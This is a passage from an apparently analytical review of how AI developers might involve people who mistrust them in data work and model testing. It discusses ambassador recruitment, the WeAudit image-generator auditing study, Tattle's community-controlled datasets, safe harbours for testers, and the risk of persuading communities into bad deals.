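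Trust seems to have mattered as well. One ambassador had organised free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years and thought this reassured people that nobody was taking advantage of them. Another kept posting on social media but got fewer contributions than hoped, so they began contacting people individually. This is the closest the project came to comparing public posts with personal messages, but the organisers don't report how many people saw each. A personal message is also harder to ignore, so a better response wouldn't necessarily reflect greater trust.

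Most of this evidence comes from nine organisers who reflected on their own work as ambassadors. They are the best source on what they did, but they can't know why other people contributed, and they had reason to see their own efforts as important. Interviews with contributors and with people who declined would be more informative.

The number of dishes is also a poor measure of how many people the ambassadors persuaded to contribute. On the project's leaderboard, Nigeria had 103 dishes from 22 contributors, Algeria had 85 from four, and all 33 dishes from the Philippines came from one person.

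The ambassadors relied heavily on friends, relatives and existing AI groups, so the project may have reached people who were poorly represented in AI data but not especially mistrustful. Some ambassadors also limited whom they asked because they didn't want to pressure friends into unpaid work. A paid project would avoid that problem, but an ambassador's reputation could still suffer if the organisers broke their promises.

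For Ruth, the equivalent might be an invitation from the legal-aid worker who helped her appeal. A developer could test this by randomly varying whether such an invitation came from a local organisation or directly from the company, keeping the task, pay and wording the same.

### Help for ordinary testers in WeAudit

WeAudit is a website that helps people without technical training look for harmful behaviour in image generators. A user can compare the pictures from two prompts side by side, see examples of known problems and check which topics other people have covered. To report a problem, the user explains what is wrong with the pictures, who could be harmed and what a better result would look like.

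In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 students at a US university spend 40 minutes testing the image generator Stable Diffusion. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with its pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Of the students' 164 reports, 74% compared pictures from different prompts. Ten people who evaluate generative AI at companies found the reports useful.

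The study measured what the students did as well as what they thought. For three weeks after the session, they could keep using the discussion forum, and 17 of the 45 posted comments. Seven of the nine most active commenters had written only one or two reports, and several said they preferred discussion to testing. A developer that offers only one way to contribute may lose people who would willingly contribute in another.

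Four months later, the researchers emailed a survey to the 37 students who had agreed to further contact. Of the 17 who replied, 15 said the session had changed their awareness of AI harms, and about half said they had since looked for bias in AI systems they used. Students who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply. The study also had no control group, so news and classes about AI in the meantime could explain some or all of the reported changes.

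Students who looked at more examples also submitted more reports per prompt they tried (correlation 0.77). The examples may have helped, or keen students may have done more of both. Some of the heaviest users of the examples also submitted close variations on them, which would raise their report counts but reveal little new.

WeAudit did not produce broad coverage either. It highlighted neglected topics, but 69% of the tags for affected groups still concerned race or gender. Deng and colleagues chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised people with an early version, so the study can't show whether WeAudit would attract or help people who mistrust AI companies.

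Some testers in the red-teaming project *STAR* would not disclose their ethnicity. WeAudit might help with this problem by letting users tick a box to say that an issue is relevant to their own identity without saying what that identity is. One company practitioner thought this would lend weight to a report without collecting more personal data. The box would also be easy to abuse, since nobody can check the answer.

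Even if a reluctant tester takes part, others may reject her findings. The researchers asked 84 crowd-workers to check the students' reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers understood why a student thought a picture was harmful. In a few cases, most checkers could not see a harm that everyone on the research team saw. The researchers suspect some of these reports came from students from marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. A company that kept only the reports most checkers understood could lose the findings it most needed.

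Paying people fairly for this work is difficult. The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report, and some who wrote few reports provided especially valuable ones. Paying per report would penalise people who search carefully, while paying for time would reward people who only pretend to search. The researchers didn't compare payment schemes and leave the question open.

Some of the same researchers have since designed a more automated version, in which AI agents suggest what to test, point out possible failures and draft the report for a human tester (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*). This could save time for someone like Ruth, who has little to spare. But if she mistrusts AI, she may not want an AI agent to write her complaint, and its suggestions could steer her away from problems that only she would have noticed.

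### Control over the data

Some contributors want a lasting say over how organisations use their work. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, kept control of the speech recordings it collected. Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, has been trying to work out what shared control should mean for data about online abuse.

*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) is a study of two of Tattle's projects between April and December 2024: a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, and a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely to hate and questions about sex-related crimes. Tattle invited social workers, journalists, activists and others who had experienced online abuse or worked to counter it to contribute. The 23 contributors to the prompt set wrote prompts in small groups over six 90-minute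 workshops and helped choose one of the set's two subjects.

The study draws on 12 interviews with contributors and staff and months of observation. The lead researcher also helped Tattle write its principles for pay and data governance, so this is an insider's account. Some contributors had worked with Tattle before, which suggests they were satisfied enough to return. But the study didn't compare them with people who received an ordinary annotation offer.

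The Tattle case is more useful for showing how much "community control" leaves undecided. Tattle wanted to treat contributors as experts, so paying them a minimum wage or even a living wage did not seem enough, but it was hard to say what would be. It also had to consider who should decide what goes into a dataset, what rights contributors keep over their work, and what Tattle owes them as the dataset's custodian. If a developer promised community control without answering these questions, nobody could check whether it had kept its promise.

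The researchers describe Tattle's work as a possible form of repair for past neglect and abuse. They draw on philosopher Margaret Walker's argument that those responsible for a wrong must acknowledge it and accept that the victim deserves redress. Tattle was trying to help with a problem it hadn't caused, so its experience can't show whether an apology from a wrongdoer would restore participation. An AI developer couldn't apologise to Ruth on behalf of the state agency. If her mistrust comes mainly from what the agency did, the agency may have to act first.

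### Legal protection for testers

A safe harbour is one remedy for the legal risk of testing a commercial model. The developer makes a binding promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. This could bring in testers who still think badly of the company, because it limits what the company can do to them.

Crime reports from Hispanic communities in Dallas rose after immigration enforcement changed, which suggests that people report more when the risk to them falls. However, the authorities there had changed what they did. Testers who have only a written promise might not believe it until they have seen the company keep it after an embarrassing discovery.

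A developer could measure the effect of a safe harbour by introducing it for one product some months before another and comparing the number of testers and serious findings for each. It should count new testers separately, because reports could also rise if existing testers stopped holding back. That would be valuable too, but it would mean that testers had become more candid, not that more people were taking part.

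A safe harbour that rules out lawsuits but lets the company close a tester's account would leave much of the risk in place. A safe harbour would also do nothing for people who expect the company to bury their findings, or for those, like Ruth, who have probably never read the terms of service.

### Trust that nobody has earned

All these measures could also persuade people to accept a bad deal. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, illustrate this with Thuy, an imaginary activist in Vietnam. A technology company pays her once to label photographs of Vietnamese cultural objects so that its image generator will depict them correctly. She is glad to help but gets no ownership of the data or the model.

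The company then charges for the improved generator, so Thuy's neighbours must pay to use something she helped build. Textbook publishers, now able to generate accurate pictures of Vietnamese life, may stop consulting and paying Vietnamese people. Accurate pictures also make it easier to impersonate Vietnamese people or spread false stories about them. Thuy took part willingly and was paid, but her community could end up worse off.

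This is a thought experiment based on the researchers' experience, so it can't show how often such harm occurs. Dalal and colleagues do not oppose participation, but they want developers to be open about who will benefit and to offer communities more than a single consultation.

Their objection applies more strongly to AI projects than to the Oakland trial. The doctors encouraged men to accept screening and vaccines that medical authorities recommend, so greater trust probably served the men's interests. A company that hired a trusted local figure to collect private conversations could persuade people just as well, but those who agreed might gain nothing.

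A developer can make commitments that outsiders can check. It could sign a contract that gives a community organisation ownership of its recordings, sets a fee for each new use, and requires the developer to publish what it did about every problem testers reported. An independent body could inspect the records and impose penalties. Contributors would then have a reason to take part that didn't depend on the developer's good intentions.

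Contributors can see whether they have been paid, and anyone can read a published list of repairs, but it is much harder to confirm that a company has removed someone's influence from a model it has already trained. Contributors may also mistrust whoever does the checking, or be unable to afford a lawyer if the company breaks its commitments. Organisations like Te Hiku can negotiate and enforce terms that an individual annotator could not.

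A trial could help to separate the effect of who invites people from the effect of what they are offered. A developer could randomly send people a plain invitation, an invitation from a trusted local figure, or an invitation from the same figure that includes a binding commitment to protect participants. If the second recruited as many people as the third, the commitment would have no effect on recruitment, and a company interested only in numbers would drop it, even though participants would still need the protection.
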